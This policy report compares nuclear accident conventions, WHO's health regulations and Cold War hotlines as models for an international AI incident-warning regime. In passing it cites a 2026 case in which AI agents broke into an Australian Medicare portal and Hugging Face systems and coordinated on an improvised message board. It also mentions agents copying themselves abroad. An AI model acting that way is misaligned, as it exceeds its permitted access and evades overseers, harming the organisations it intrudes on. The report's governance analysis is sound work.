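Japan could not have hidden the Fukushima accident and did not want to, but it had difficulty finding out how bad the accident was. The IAEA was in touch with Japanese regulators on 11 March 2011, the day an earthquake and tsunami cut the power that cooled the reactors. The plant's operators could not see into the reactors, and the notification convention requires a state to share only the information it has. Yukiya Amano, the head of the IAEA, publicly asked for fuller and faster reports and flew to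 Tokyo. Japan rated the accident at level 4, then at level 5 on 18 March, and at level 7, the maximum, only on 12 April. In early April the plant's owner released about 10,000 tonnes of slightly radioactive water into the sea, and South Korea complained that it had received no warning.

Even a state that is willing to share information may be unable to say much in the first days of an accident. The IAEA had little authority to publish its own judgement. In September 2011, its members adopted a non-binding action plan that asked the agency to analyse emergencies and forecast how they might develop.

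A radioactive release in 2017 tested the notification convention because no country reported an accident. In late September and early October, monitors across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive by-product of nuclear fission. France's radiation safety institute calculated that the release had happened between the Volga and the Urals. Russia's weather service had measured high levels near Mayak, a plant in that region that reprocesses spent nuclear fuel, but the state nuclear company Rosatom denied that an accident had occurred. In 2019 about 70 scientists pooled some 1,300 measurements and concluded that Mayak was the most likely source. Russia has still not accepted this conclusion.

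Monitors detected the release, but the convention had almost no effect. Its threshold for requiring notification is loose enough that a state can also use it to justify not giving a warning. Concentrations outside Russia were too low to endanger health, so even if Mayak was the source, Russia could argue that the release had no "radiological safety significance" for any other state and that it owed no warning.

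An explosion on 8 August 2019 at a navy test range in Nyonoksa, on Russia's White Sea coast, killed at least five Rosatom employees. The nearby city of Severodvinsk reported a brief rise in radiation, while the defence ministry said that levels were normal. Rosatom said the team had been working on an "isotope power source". US officials said that the explosion involved a nuclear-powered missile and that a nuclear reaction caused it. The notification convention covers every reactor, but it covers isotope power sources only in space objects, so if Rosatom's account is correct, only the voluntary clause would apply.

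Two days later, Russian monitoring stations began to drop out of the network that detects nuclear tests. A Russian official said, when asked, that sending the data was voluntary, which was true because the test-ban treaty behind the network has never entered into force. Stations abroad kept working, but a small release may not reach them in measurable amounts. Independent monitoring makes a large accident almost impossible to hide, but a state may still be able to hide a small one.

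### How well the model fits AI

The conventions were adopted five months after the disaster, and this speed is what most attracts people who work on AI. The Option Space, a newsletter that compared Chernobyl with other historical crises, gives several reasons for it. The IAEA already had the lawyers and nuclear experts to draft a text, and the Soviet Union was already a member. The fallout had crossed many borders, and its origin was unmistakable. Moscow was also entering a period of greater openness. By contrast, the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979 harmed nobody abroad, and it led to American reforms and voluntary IAEA programmes but no treaty. The newsletter concludes that an AI disaster may not readily produce an agreement unless governments build the institutions first.

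*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), the Chatham House paper that recommends drafting treaty texts in advance, reaches a similar view from other cases, finding that crises mostly lead to the use of existing mechanisms instead of the creation of new ones. The 1986 drafters had some existing material to work from. After Three Mile Island, the IAEA had issued voluntary guidelines on exchanging information and on mutual assistance, and the drafters turned them into law. For AI, the nearest equivalents are the OECD's reporting form and the networks of safety institutes, and neither includes a duty to warn.

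Article 1 is a better model for an AI threshold than existing AI laws in one respect, because a rule based on it would apply as soon as serious harm abroad was likely. Gomez and colleagues point out that under California's Senate Bill 53, the theft of a model's weights becomes a critical safety incident only if it results in death, injury or property damage. The article's test of significance across borders would transfer badly to AI. Radiation comes in measurable doses, which gives experts a basis for arguing about significance, and most reactor faults stay within one country. Leading AI models have users nearly everywhere, so almost any fault in one could have effects across borders, and officials would have no comparable way to measure whether those effects were significant.

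A government also has to know about an incident before it can notify others. Nuclear operators need a licence, and regulators inspect their plants and often station inspectors there. AI companies are under much looser supervision. A convention could have bound the United States to warn Australia about the Medicare portal, but for at least 29 days the only known record of the agent's entry was in OpenAI's files. A treaty would therefore need to be backed by a requirement that companies report incidents to their governments, with a shorter deadline than the one the treaty sets for governments.

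Russia's behaviour in 2017 and 2019 suggests that the missing penalties are a flaw, but they may also be why rivals could sign the treaty. Wilkinson and colleagues doubt that China can accept verification that gives outsiders access to confidential weights and training processes. A plain duty to notify requires no such access, which removes one large obstacle to agreement but also means that nobody could check a denial.

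With radiation, neighbouring states can partly make up for this by monitoring it themselves. Under the convention, a state that has no nuclear activities of its own and borders a nuclear state outside the treaty may ask the IAEA to study how to set up a monitoring system. AI has no equivalent. The closest parallel to Forsmark in 2026 was Hugging Face, which caught OpenAI's agents in its systems. It could not tell from this whose agents they were, and it had no counterpart to the wind patterns that help trace radiation to its source. It would also have detected nothing if the agents had gone elsewhere.

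### Proposals for an AI version

The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) lists both conventions among its models. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge led the work, one of the few such proposals with both Chinese and Western authorship. It recommends a transnational network, under the United Nations or a similar body, to track advanced AI and share information about capabilities and safety incidents. It also praises the nuclear system for combining coercion with cooperation, but the coercion comes from inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which look for diverted nuclear material. The two accident conventions have no inspectors, so a country that copied only them would get cooperation without the coercion.

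In *We Need a Plan for When Superintelligent AI Breaks Loose*, an opinion article summarised by the Centre for International Law in Singapore, the legal scholar Jon Truby calls for a UN-backed framework that goes beyond notification. It would include agreed warning signs, triggers for declaring a crisis, shutdown measures and a single authorised channel for communication and containment. He fears that governments and companies acting separately would make matters worse. A single channel would prevent contradictory messages, but it would also be a single point of failure that an AI system able to break into networks might reach. The 1986 notification convention lets a state warn its neighbours directly or through the IAEA, an arrangement that is slower to coordinate but harder to block.

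An article in Just Security, a website on law and national security, argues against starting with a new institution, because the world cannot wait for anything like the decade of ratification that preceded the IAEA. It proposes a network of the existing AI safety institutes, including China's, with binding commitments to exchange data within 24 to 48 hours whenever harm from AI crosses a border, alongside notification agreements between major economies. This could start sooner than a new agency. The prospects of a new agency also have to be judged against the troubles that the IAEA and the OPCW, the international chemical weapons watchdog, have had over Iran, Syria and Russia, which Lawfare examines. But the network's deadline would start only when harm crossed a border. Under that rule, the deadline for sharing data on Chernobyl would have started when the radioactive cloud reached another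 country, not when the reactor exploded.

Delay is a weaker objection to a notification treaty than to an agency. The 1986 notification convention needed three states to enter into force, and did so 31 days after it was adopted. An AI convention with the same clause could begin with the United States, China and one other country, if the first two were willing to join at the start.

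## Disease outbreaks: the International Health Regulations

The International Health Regulations require states to report dangerous outbreaks to the World Health Organization (WHO) and allow its Director-General to declare an international emergency. Governments have used them far more often than the nuclear conventions, so there is a long record of what governments do when a warning may cost them trade and tourism. In *IHR Operational Processes*, Hamblion (2023) counted 4,861 events that reached WHO between 2007 and 2022, seven of which became international emergencies.

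### SARS and the rewriting of the rules

SARS, a severe pneumonia caused by a coronavirus, appeared in the southern Chinese province of Guangdong in November 2002. China first reported it to WHO on 11 February 2003, after rumours had already reached the organisation. Ten days later an infected doctor from Guangdong checked into a Hong Kong hotel, and other guests carried the virus to Vietnam, Singapore and Canada. Officials in Beijing kept hiding cases there until April, when a military surgeon, Jiang Yanyong, wrote to the media. SARS infected more than 8,000 people and killed 774.

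China's silence in those months did not break any international rule. The regulations then in force dated from 1969 and covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever. WHO's member states adopted a new version at the World Health Assembly in May 2005, and it took effect in 2007. The new version replaced the list with a test that could apply to any outbreak, including one of unknown cause. It also allowed WHO to act on information from sources other than the government concerned.

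### From a local clinic to an international emergency

Each state names a national focal point, an office that WHO can reach at any hour. The office sends urgent messages to WHO and passes information around its own government. Passing the news around within government was the slow part in Canberra after OpenAI's email about the Medicare portal.

The World Health Assembly's *Strengthening preparedness for and response to public health emergencies through targeted amendments* (2024) sets out the current text of the Regulations, which gives national officials 48 hours to assess an urgent report from a clinic or a local health department. If the event qualifies for notification, the national focal point must notify WHO within 24 hours of the assessment. A warning should therefore reach WHO within three days of reaching the capital. These deadlines do not cover the time before the report reaches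 the capital, when a doctor may not recognise the disease or a mayor may choose not to report it.

A single case of smallpox, SARS, wild polio or a new subtype of human influenza always qualifies. For everything else, officials use a test in Annex 2 of the regulations, which consists of four questions:

- Is the event seriously harming public health, or could it?
- Is it out of the ordinary, or a surprise for that place and season?
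- Is there a real chance that it will reach other countries?
- Are other governments likely to restrict travel or trade because of it?

If the answer to any two of these questions is yes, the state must notify. Officials can therefore be obliged to report an outbreak that has killed nobody, if it is unusual enough and likely to spread to other countries. Under the question about restrictions, the chance that other countries will overreact counts as a reason to notify. Enquiries from foreign officials or journalists are enough to answer yes to that question. When officials have too little information to answer the questions, the regulations encourage them to consult WHO in confidence.

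WHO staff scan news reports and other open sources for outbreaks without waiting for governments to report them. Hamblion reports monthly averages of 60,000 pieces of information, 1,000 relevant signals and 35 new events. If a report looks serious, WHO asks the government concerned to verify it, and the government has 24 hours to reply and share what it knows. In 2022 WHO received 66% of replies within 24 to 48 hours. If a state refuses WHO's help, WHO can share its own information with other states if the danger is great enough. States must also report infected travellers or contaminated goods that arrive from abroad, so neighbours may report an outbreak that a country conceals.

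Most communication under the Regulations happens out of public view. WHO posts alerts on a secure website for national focal points and generally keeps a state's notification confidential until the disease has spread abroad, control has become unlikely or the Director-General has declared an emergency. Confidentiality makes it less risky for a state to report early, though it can leave other governments waiting for information.

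A "public health emergency of international concern" is an extraordinary event that puts other states at risk through the spread of disease and may need a coordinated response. The Director-General consults the affected state and an Emergency Committee of outside experts, including at least one nominated by that state. The state can present its case to the committee but cannot postpone the meeting or veto the outcome. The Director-General makes the final decision and, after declaring an emergency, issues temporary recommendations on matters such as screening and travel. These are not binding and lapse after three months unless renewed.

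### H1N1 in 2009 and Ebola in 2014

WHO declared its first emergency under the new rules on 25 April 2009, over H1N1 swine flu. Mexico had confirmed an outbreak of respiratory illness to WHO 13 days earlier, and the United States had reported its own first cases promptly. The warning system worked much as its drafters intended. Mexico still suffered for its openness, as several governments stopped flights and others banned pork, which does not transmit flu.

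The virus turned out to be milder than many experts had feared, and critics accused WHO of exaggerating the threat to please vaccine makers. In 2011 a review committee chaired by Harvey Fineberg found no evidence of this, but it criticised WHO for keeping the names of its Emergency Committee members secret during the pandemic. WHO had withheld the names to protect members from lobbying, which made the accusation harder to answer.

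WHO was much slower over Ebola. Guinea notified it of an outbreak on 23 March 2014. In June the aid organisation Médecins Sans Frontières, whose staff were treating patients, called the epidemic out of control. WHO did not declare an emergency until 8 August, 138 days after the notification. By then almost 1,000 people had died. Internal emails published by the Associated Press in 2015 showed that WHO officials had discussed a declaration in June and feared it would anger the affected countries and damage their economies. An independent panel under Barbara Stocking, a former head of Oxfam in Britain, called the delay unjustifiable and proposed an intermediate level of alert. It also found that nearly a quarter of WHO's members had imposed travel bans or other measures that WHO had not recommended.

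Guinea reported the outbreak late, since the first patient had probably fallen ill in December 2013, but the longest delay came after Guinea's notification. An organization that receives warnings can hesitate to act on them for the same reasons that a state hesitates to send them.

### COVID-19, from 31 December 2019 to 30 January 2020

The first public news of COVID-19 came from officials in the Chinese city of Wuhan, not through a notification to WHO.

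| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2019 | WHO's office in China finds a notice about 27 pneumonia cases on the website of Wuhan's health commission. WHO's scanning of open sources picks up a media report on the same cluster |
| 1 January 2020 | WHO asks China to verify the reports |
| 3 January | China tells WHO of 44 cases of unknown cause |
| 5 January | WHO alerts all states through its secure website and publishes its first notice |
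| 9 January | Chinese authorities attribute the outbreak to a new coronavirus |
| 11 January | A team led by a Shanghai scientist publishes the virus's genome |
| 13 January | Thailand reports the first known case outside China |
| 20 January | China confirms that the virus passes from person to person |
| 22–23 January | The Emergency Committee meets and cannot agree. Wuhan goes into lockdown on the second day |
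| 30 January | The committee meets again, and the Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, declares an emergency |

Because WHO could use unofficial sources, it could act on the first day without waiting for a notification from Beijing. China then took two days to send a reply that was due in one. The lack of information about transmission between people did more damage. Doctors in Wuhan suspected such transmission well before 20 January, but WHO could only ask for the facts and could not look for them itself without Chinese permission.

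The delay from 22 to 30 January was different. By then Wuhan was closing its transport links, and several other countries had cases. The committee was split, and the Director-General could only declare an emergency or not declare one. The committee suggested that WHO consider an intermediate level of alert, as Stocking's panel had five years earlier.

WHO's member states asked for an inquiry in May 2020. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response (2021) concluded that the alert system had been "too slow — and too meek" and that WHO was "under-powered". The panel thought the outbreak probably met the criteria for an emergency by 22 January 2020. It wanted WHO to be able to publish information about outbreaks without a government's approval and to send investigators at short notice. A separate committee, which reviewed the regulations, thought the text was broadly sound and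 put more of the blame on states that had not followed it.

Neither a faster declaration nor stronger powers would have been enough alone. Helen Clark, the panel's co-chair and a former prime minister of New Zealand, called the declaration the loudest alarm available and said many countries had then taken "minimal action", according to Health Policy Watch's *Lacking Resources & Authority, WHO Was Too Slow To Act Against COVID-19*. Many governments acted only after WHO first used the word "pandemic" on 11 March, although the word had no legal force under the regulations.

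### What South Africa got for reporting Omicron

On 24 November 2021, South Africa reported a new variant of the COVID-19 virus to WHO, days after its scientists first saw the unusual genetic sequences. The scientists announced it publicly the next day, and that evening Britain said it would halt flights from South Africa and five neighbouring countries. The European Union and the United States followed within days. WHO named the variant Omicron on 26 November and advised against such bans.

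The South African government complained that other countries were punishing it for being good at detection. Dutch laboratories soon found Omicron in samples taken on 19 and 23 November, so the variant had been in Europe before South Africa reported it. Britain lifted its travel restrictions in mid-December, and the United States lifted its own at the end of the month. By then southern African countries had lost bookings for much of their summer tourist season.

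Article 43 covers bans of this kind. A state may go beyond WHO's recommendations if no less restrictive measure would give the same protection. It must explain its reasons to WHO, which can ask it to reconsider but cannot require it to. The bans may have given countries some time to prepare, but they also gave other health ministries a reason to hesitate before reporting the next variant. Economists have studied how such penalties affect reporting, which matters for AI companies as well as states.

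The same thing happened in 2026. WHO's *Ebola Bundibugyo Virus Disease Outbreak* (2026) reports that WHO received an alert on 5 May about an unknown and often fatal illness in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. A laboratory identified a rare type of Ebola ten days later. Part of that delay was technical. Health Policy Watch quotes Tedros as saying that the standard test was designed for a more common strain and could not detect this one. Uganda reported two cases in travellers from the Congo, and Tedros declared an emergency on 17 May, 12 days after the alert. In WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026), he thanked both governments for their frankness and asked all other countries not to close borders or restrict travel.

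By 28 May, 15 countries had imposed restrictions (Cullinan, 2026, *Africa CDC Chief Condemns Ebola Travel Restrictions and Broken Aid Promises*). The United States was the first, and its ban included South Sudan, which had no cases. Uganda, whose openness Tedros had just praised, closed its own border with the Congo. Tedros warned that such measures could discourage countries from reporting openly (The Express Tribune, 2026, *World Health Organisation chief warns countries against travel restrictions due to Ebola*). The early alarm also did not stop the epidemic, which by mid-October was the largest Ebola outbreak on record in the Congo (TravelHealthPro, *Ebola disease*).

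### The 2024 amendments and the American withdrawal

After COVID-19, states spent more than a year negotiating amendments to the Regulations. Disputes over money and compliance almost ended the talks, but states adopted the amendments on 1 June 2024, the last day of that year's World Health Assembly. The amendments took effect in September 2025 for the states that had not rejected them.

The 2024 amendments created a new top level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency". It applies to a communicable disease that is spreading widely across several states, overwhelming their health systems and causing substantial social or economic disruption, and that needs rapid, coordinated international action. The Director-General can declare one when there is a high risk of the first three conditions, before they are met. The declaration still leads only to non-binding recommendations. Stocking's panel and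 the 2020 committee had both wanted an extra level below the existing emergency, but the states added one above it.

Other changes were smaller. States must now explicitly apply the Annex 2 test to clusters of severe respiratory disease of unknown cause, like the one in Wuhan in December 2019. Each state must have a national authority to coordinate its work under the regulations. A new committee of all the parties will oversee implementation, but its role is only "facilitative and consultative". The states did not adopt the Independent Panel's recommendation to give WHO the right to send investigators without permission.

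Tedros first used the new scale for the 2026 Ebola outbreak, which he judged to be an international emergency but not a pandemic one. According to WHO (2026), he was the first Director-General to declare an emergency before the Emergency Committee had met. The committee agreed with him two days later. He risked being wrong in public, but he needed no new power to act first, because the regulations had always left the final decision to the Director-General.

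The United States rejected the amendments on 18 July 2025, one day before the deadline. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) and the State Department argued that the amendments would let WHO influence American health policy and did too little about China's influence over WHO. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, also said that WHO could order lockdowns. Lawyers quoted in *RFK Jr., HHS Wrong About WHO Power Under Updated Global Health Regulations* (2025) called this plainly incorrect because WHO's recommendations are not binding. Lawrence Gostin of Georgetown University, who helped draft the amendments, pointed out that Kennedy was criticising WHO both for having enforcement powers and for not enforcing the rules against China.

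The United States completed its withdrawal from WHO on 22 January 2026, citing the handling of COVID-19 and political influence by member states, according to CDC's *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal* (2026). It is less clear whether the country remains bound by the 2005 regulations. HHS said in 2025 that the amendments would have bound the country despite its withdrawal, which suggests that leaving WHO does not automatically mean leaving the regulations.

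### What would carry over to AI

The regulations already cover some AI events. The regulations define an event as a manifestation of disease or "an occurrence that creates a potential for disease", whatever its source. If someone used an AI model to make and release a pathogen, the state where it happened would have to notify WHO. If an AI agent disabled hospital computers, the incident would not meet the definition unless disease was likely to follow.

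Several writers want to apply the regulations' method to AI emergencies. *The World Is Not Prepared for an AI Emergency* treats the regulations as one part of a playbook that governments could assemble from existing law, without a new institution. Global Biz Outlook's *The World Is Not Ready for an AI Emergency*, another version of the same article, adds the problem of who speaks to the public when official channels have been compromised. Health officials seldom face that problem because a virus cannot interfere with their communications. Using existing law would save years of negotiation, but WHO's authority covers only disease, so someone would still need the power to declare an AI emergency, as the Director-General can for disease.

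*Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) cites Annex 2 and proposes criteria for escalating an AI incident beyond one country. The criteria are meant to give governments a common reference point while leaving each free to choose its response under its own law. The regulations also combine a shared test with national decisions. South Africa's experience shows the weakness of this arrangement, because the shared test leads a country to send a warning but other governments remain free to respond in ways that punish it. After an AI incident, the reporting country might have its models blocked abroad or lose foreign contracts.

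A graded alarm would suit AI, provided that most of the grades covered less serious events. OpenAI's staff saw agents using an improvised message board weeks before the Hugging Face intrusion. This discovery would not have justified declaring a worldwide emergency, but it might have justified a confidential notice to the governments and companies most likely to be affected. Each grade would also need a prepared response. When WHO raised its highest alarm in January 2020, many governments had not decided in advance what they would do.

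WHO's use of unofficial sources would be hard to copy for AI incidents. The OECD's incident monitor already tracks news reports, but WHO also asks a particular government for an answer within 24 hours, and it usually knows which government to ask because the patients are in a particular place. When Hugging Face disclosed its intrusion on 16 July 2026, nobody outside OpenAI could have said where the agents came from. An AI body could have asked every state with a frontier developer about them, and each government could have asked its companies. OpenAI took four days to make the connection itself, and a direct question might have shortened that. Gomez and Machado make the related point that triggers work only if designers specify who holds which information at each stage of an incident.

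An AI rule would also need to assign the duty to notify differently. The regulations place it on the state where the event is occurring. In the Medicare case the developer was American and the server Australian, and an agent that had copied itself abroad might be running in a third country. The rule could require the developer's state to notify and the other states to report what they find, as health ministries do with infected travellers. Otherwise each government could assume that another was responsible for notifying.

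An international body for AI emergencies would probably have no more power to compel states than WHO does. Governments have mostly reported outbreaks anyway, partly because sick travellers would reveal them. Under a voluntary system for AI, they would feel less of that pressure. Stronger powers seem unlikely because the two essential members would be the United States, which rejected even the mild 2024 amendments to the Regulations, and China, whose conduct in 2020 prompted the demand for such powers.

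*A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* draws on public health, nuclear and cyber precedents but recommends a much smaller arrangement, a voluntary line between the two countries limited to technical information about incidents. The proposal keeps one feature that made the focal points useful, regular communication in ordinary times. By 2020 China and WHO had been exchanging messages through theirs for more than a decade, so WHO at least had an established contact when it asked about Wuhan on New Year's Day.

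## Cold War hotlines and incident-prevention agreements

The nuclear and health systems mostly carry warnings between governments that do not expect to attack one another. The United States and the Soviet Union each feared a nuclear strike by the other, so from 1963 they built up direct communication lines and rules to keep either side from mistaking an accident for the start of a war. The United States and China have had similar lines since 1998, but China has often not answered them.

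### The 1962 crisis and the first hotline

In October 1962 the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba, and the two leaders had to bargain through ordinary diplomatic channels. Some messages arrived many hours late (Miller 2020, *Nuclear Hotlines*). At one point President John Kennedy and his advisers had two contradictory letters from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, and could only guess at what Moscow intended. The Soviet embassy in Washington sent its telegrams by messenger, and the ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, recalled praying that the man would take them straight to the telegraph office and not stop to chat with a girl on the way (Ruhl 2024, *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*).

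Two months after the Cuban Missile Crisis, the United States proposed a direct link between Washington and Moscow. Earlier proposals, from 1958 onwards, had not succeeded, but the Soviet Union accepted this one. The two sides signed an agreement on 20 June 1963 and opened the line on 30 August.

The hotline carried written messages between teleprinters in Washington and Moscow by cable, with a radio circuit in reserve. Using text gave each leader time to read carefully before replying. Later upgrades added satellites, fax and, in 2008, email.

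The hotline's first serious use was in the Six-Day War of June 1967, when the superpowers backed opposite sides and exchanged 20 messages. The United States used it to prevent the Soviet Union from misreading American fleet movements in the Mediterranean, according to the State Department account in the Atomic Archive's *Hot Line Agreement (1963)*. President Lyndon Johnson also tried to reassure the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that Washington wanted a ceasefire.

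Kosygin used the same line to make a threat on 10 June. He complained that Johnson's information about Israel halting its attack on Syria was false, and warned of a clash leading to "a grave catastrophe" unless the fighting stopped within hours. Johnson ordered the US Sixth Fleet closer to the Syrian coast to show resolve. Miller points out that the danger passed partly because Israel had by then captured the Golan Heights and was ready to stop.

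The line's speed also had a drawback. Miller cites research showing that leaders in 1967 overlooked the results of an important meeting between diplomats because the report travelled through slower channels. Neither side had used the hotline as tension rose in the weeks before the war.

### Rules for using the line

The 1963 agreement created a line but did not say which events called for a message. Washington and Moscow filled part of that gap on 30 September 1971 with the Accidents Measures Agreement, whose text is in the U.S. State Department's *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War*. Each government promised to notify the other immediately in two situations, if the event could create a risk of nuclear war:

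- An accident, an unauthorised act or some other unexplained incident might detonate a nuclear weapon. The weapon's owner must also try to disarm or destroy it.
- Missile-warning systems detect unidentified objects, or there are signs of interference with those systems or their communications.

Each side also had to notify the other before launching missiles beyond its own territory in the other's direction. The two governments were to send urgent messages mainly over the hotline, and either could use it to ask about an unexplained nuclear incident.

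The agreement went further than the 1986 nuclear accident convention, which makes reporting weapons accidents voluntary. It also required a government that detected an unidentified object to give notice, even if it did not know where the object came from. The 1986 convention puts the duty on the state responsible for the accident. The difference would matter for AI, where the victim may notice an intrusion first, as Hugging Face did.

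A government that reports interference with its warning system admits to a rival that it may be less able to detect an attack. Both governments accepted this, presumably because either might otherwise take the interference as the start of an attack. The agreement has no inspectors or penalties, and each side decides for itself whether an event could lead to war.

The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement dealt with the more frequent danger of warships and aircraft harassing one another and sometimes colliding. Negotiators finished in only two nine-day sessions. Smith, in *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, credits the short talks to the naval staffs, who kept them practical and away from political attention.

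The agreement required captains near the other side's ships to avoid collisions and to signal their intentions with internationally recognised signals, which sailors could understand without a common language. It banned mock attacks on the other side's ships and aircraft, and a 1973 protocol extended the ban to non-military ships. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the two navies normally had to give three to five days' notice of activities that might endanger ships or aircraft. They reported incidents through the naval attachés in each capital.

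The two navies also agreed to meet every year to review what had gone wrong. They were still meeting in July 2019, according to the U.S. Navy's *INCSEA 2019 Statement* (2019), although relations had deteriorated badly after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014. Dangerous encounters continued despite the rules, and the United States reported several aggressive approaches by Russian ships and aircraft in the year before the 2016 meeting. Admiral John Richardson, who then led the U.S. Navy, said that the Americans used the meeting to tell the Russians that such behaviour was "just not helpful" (Stars and Stripes, 2016). Because the meeting was already scheduled, neither government had to make a political gesture by calling one.

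### The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers

In September 1983 a Soviet warning system falsely reported five American missile launches, and one officer, Stanislav Petrov, decided not to raise the alarm further. That November, Soviet forces raised their readiness after misreading a NATO nuclear exercise. Earlier that year, a group led by two US senators, Sam Nunn and John Warner, had called for centres in both countries that would watch around the clock for events that could lead to a nuclear incident. Warner had signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement as Navy Secretary.

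The agreement the two governments signed on 15 September 1987 was narrower than the senators wanted. Each side set up a Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, the American one in the State Department and the Soviet one in the Defence Ministry. Their main job was to exchange notices that arms control agreements required. They were not meant to manage crises, according to the U.S. State Department's *Agreement on the Establishment of Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers*. *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (Gottemoeller and Zhukov, 2023) cites CIA reports that Soviet negotiators had insisted on keeping the centres' work strictly nuclear.

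The centres opened on 1 April 1988. They exchanged faxes by satellite on machines of the same make and model, with encryption keys on floppy disks. Each side wrote in its own language. The two governments agreed the content and format of the notices in advance. A launch notice, for example, gave the planned date, launch area and impact area. Staff did not need a new political decision to send each notice.

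Staff at the American centre are on duty 24 hours a day. They translate incoming messages immediately and pass them to the relevant agencies. They and their Russian counterparts test the line every two hours.

The two centres exchanged 1,800 messages in their first year. By the tenth anniversary, the American centre was handling about 15,000 notifications a year under nearly 20 agreements, many of them with other countries. The exchange continued after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. That year the United States sent 1,182 notifications under New START, a treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons, and received 891. Russia suspended the treaty in February 2023, but the two sides kept testing the line and using it for notices of ballistic missile launches.

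The centres have handled heavy traffic, but there is little public evidence that they prevented a war. Rose Gottemoeller and Daniil Zhukov concede this, even though Gottemoeller negotiated New START for the United States and is a sympathetic judge. Their best example of the centres' usefulness is from 11 September 2001, when the United States put its forces on high alert after the terrorist attacks. The military link in the Pentagon was down, so Richard Armitage, the deputy secretary of state, told Moscow through the centre that the alert was "not directed at Russia". The centre could send this message at once, though no treaty covered it, because the people and equipment were already in place.

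### The Norwegian rocket

On 25 January 1995, Russian early-warning radar detected a rocket rising from the Norwegian coast. It was a Black Brant XII, a research rocket. Russia put its strategic forces on high alert, and President Boris Yeltsin and his senior commanders spent several minutes considering whether to activate the briefcases from which they could authorise a nuclear strike. Gottemoeller and Zhukov describe the incident as perhaps one of the closest nuclear calls the world has seen, although some specialists on Russian forces think the danger has been exaggerated.

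Norwegian scientists had notified Russia's Foreign Ministry before the launch, following the established procedure. For reasons still unknown, the notice never reached the Defence Ministry, so the radar crews did not know what they were seeing.

Gottemoeller and Zhukov think a notice sent to the Russian risk reduction centre would have reached the right people. This is plausible because the centre was inside the Defence Ministry and handled launch notices every week, but nobody can test it. A sender can follow all the rules and still fail to warn the people who need to know. The Medicare warning similarly stalled inside the Australian government.

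### The lines between Washington and Beijing

In March 1971 White House aide John Holdridge advised Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, to offer China a hotline. He expected that the Chinese "could easily accept this proposal". The United States and China did not announce a secure telephone link between their presidents until April 1998. They agreed on a separate defence telephone link in February 2008 and added video in 2015.

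*Seatbelts for Speeders* (Freeman and McFarland, 2026) reviews events since 1998. The table also includes attempts at contact through embassies and ship radios, because they show how quickly anyone in the Chinese system replied.

| Year | Event | Contact |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | The United States accidentally bombs the Chinese embassy in Belgrade | President Jiang Zemin refuses Bill Clinton's call for several days |
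| 2001 | A US surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collide | China's foreign ministry takes 12 hours to answer the US ambassador |
| 2016 | A Chinese vessel seizes a US underwater drone | The vessel acknowledges US radio messages, then ignores them |
| 2020 | China fears an American attack before the US election | General Mark Milley reaches his counterpart and reassures him |
| 2022 | Nancy Pelosi, Speaker of the House of Representatives, visits Taiwan | Milley and the defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, cannot reach their counterparts |
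| 2023 | The United States shoots down a Chinese balloon over its coast | The defence minister, Wei Fenghe, refuses Austin's call |

The defence link did not exist in 1999 or 2001, so those delays are not evidence of its quality. It existed by 2023, and American officials thought it was meant for such incidents, but China's Defence Ministry said that the United States had "not created the proper atmosphere" for a conversation.

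The contacts of 2020 went much better. The Pentagon had learned from unofficial meetings between American and Chinese experts that Beijing was worried about an "October surprise", a military strike to help Donald Trump win the election. Milley, the top US military officer, reportedly told his counterpart: "If we're going to attack, I'm going to call you ahead of time." He gave this reassurance over the hotline, but the Americans knew to offer it only because of the informal meetings.

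### Why China does not answer

One explanation is that Chinese leaders think hotlines make American risk-taking safer. The United States regularly sends ships and surveillance aircraft close to China. On this view, American commanders will send them closer if a phone call can always settle a collision. Freeman and McFarland describe this as giving seatbelts to speeders. The Carnegie Endowment (2021) quotes Tan Kefei, a Chinese Defence Ministry spokesman, who said that Washington should not ask for a hotline "while it keeps boosting its military presence in the Asia-Pacific".

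Chinese scholars have also described silence as a deliberate tactic. The Jamestown Foundation's *Understanding the PRC's Selective Use of Military Hotlines* cites Wang Xue of Nanjing University, who writes that China refuses or delays calls to show resolve and apply pressure. China's lines with its neighbours fit this account. It set up a naval hotline with Vietnam when relations were good, stopped answering its line with the Philippines when they were bad, and suspended its hotline with Taiwan in 2016 after a less friendly president took office. China also took the call in 2020, when it feared an attack, but refused one in 2023, when it did not.

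The Jamestown Foundation concludes that an unanswered call means Beijing sees no immediate danger of escalation. That may be a reasonable guess in a balloon incident, but it would be risky to assume the same in a new kind of event, which officials might ignore because they had not understood it.

Cold War history suggests a related reason. Washington and Moscow had roughly equal forces, and each feared a surprise attack by the other. Hu Bo of Peking University argues that China, as the weaker side, cannot risk being as open in a crisis. If he is right, China might become more willing to talk as its forces grow.

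The competing explanation is that the lines themselves are at fault. Before the two sides can speak on the defence link, one must give notice, the other must agree to talk, and they must fix a time. The Jamestown Foundation reports that China has 48 hours to respond. According to Geographical, which cites the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, China's first reply may only ask which level of official the Americans expect to talk to.

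A hotline message to China may have to pass through intermediaries before it reaches anyone who can act on it. In *China* (Mishra, 2024), an interview, the nuclear policy scholar Tong Zhao says that a telecommunications office at the leadership's headquarters reportedly receives defence hotline messages and decides which military body should get them. Military officers are reluctant to speak to Americans without permission from the political leadership, and lower officials who did so could face accusations of foreign influence. The defence minister, whom the Americans usually try to call, has little power, and in 2024 he did not sit on the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces.

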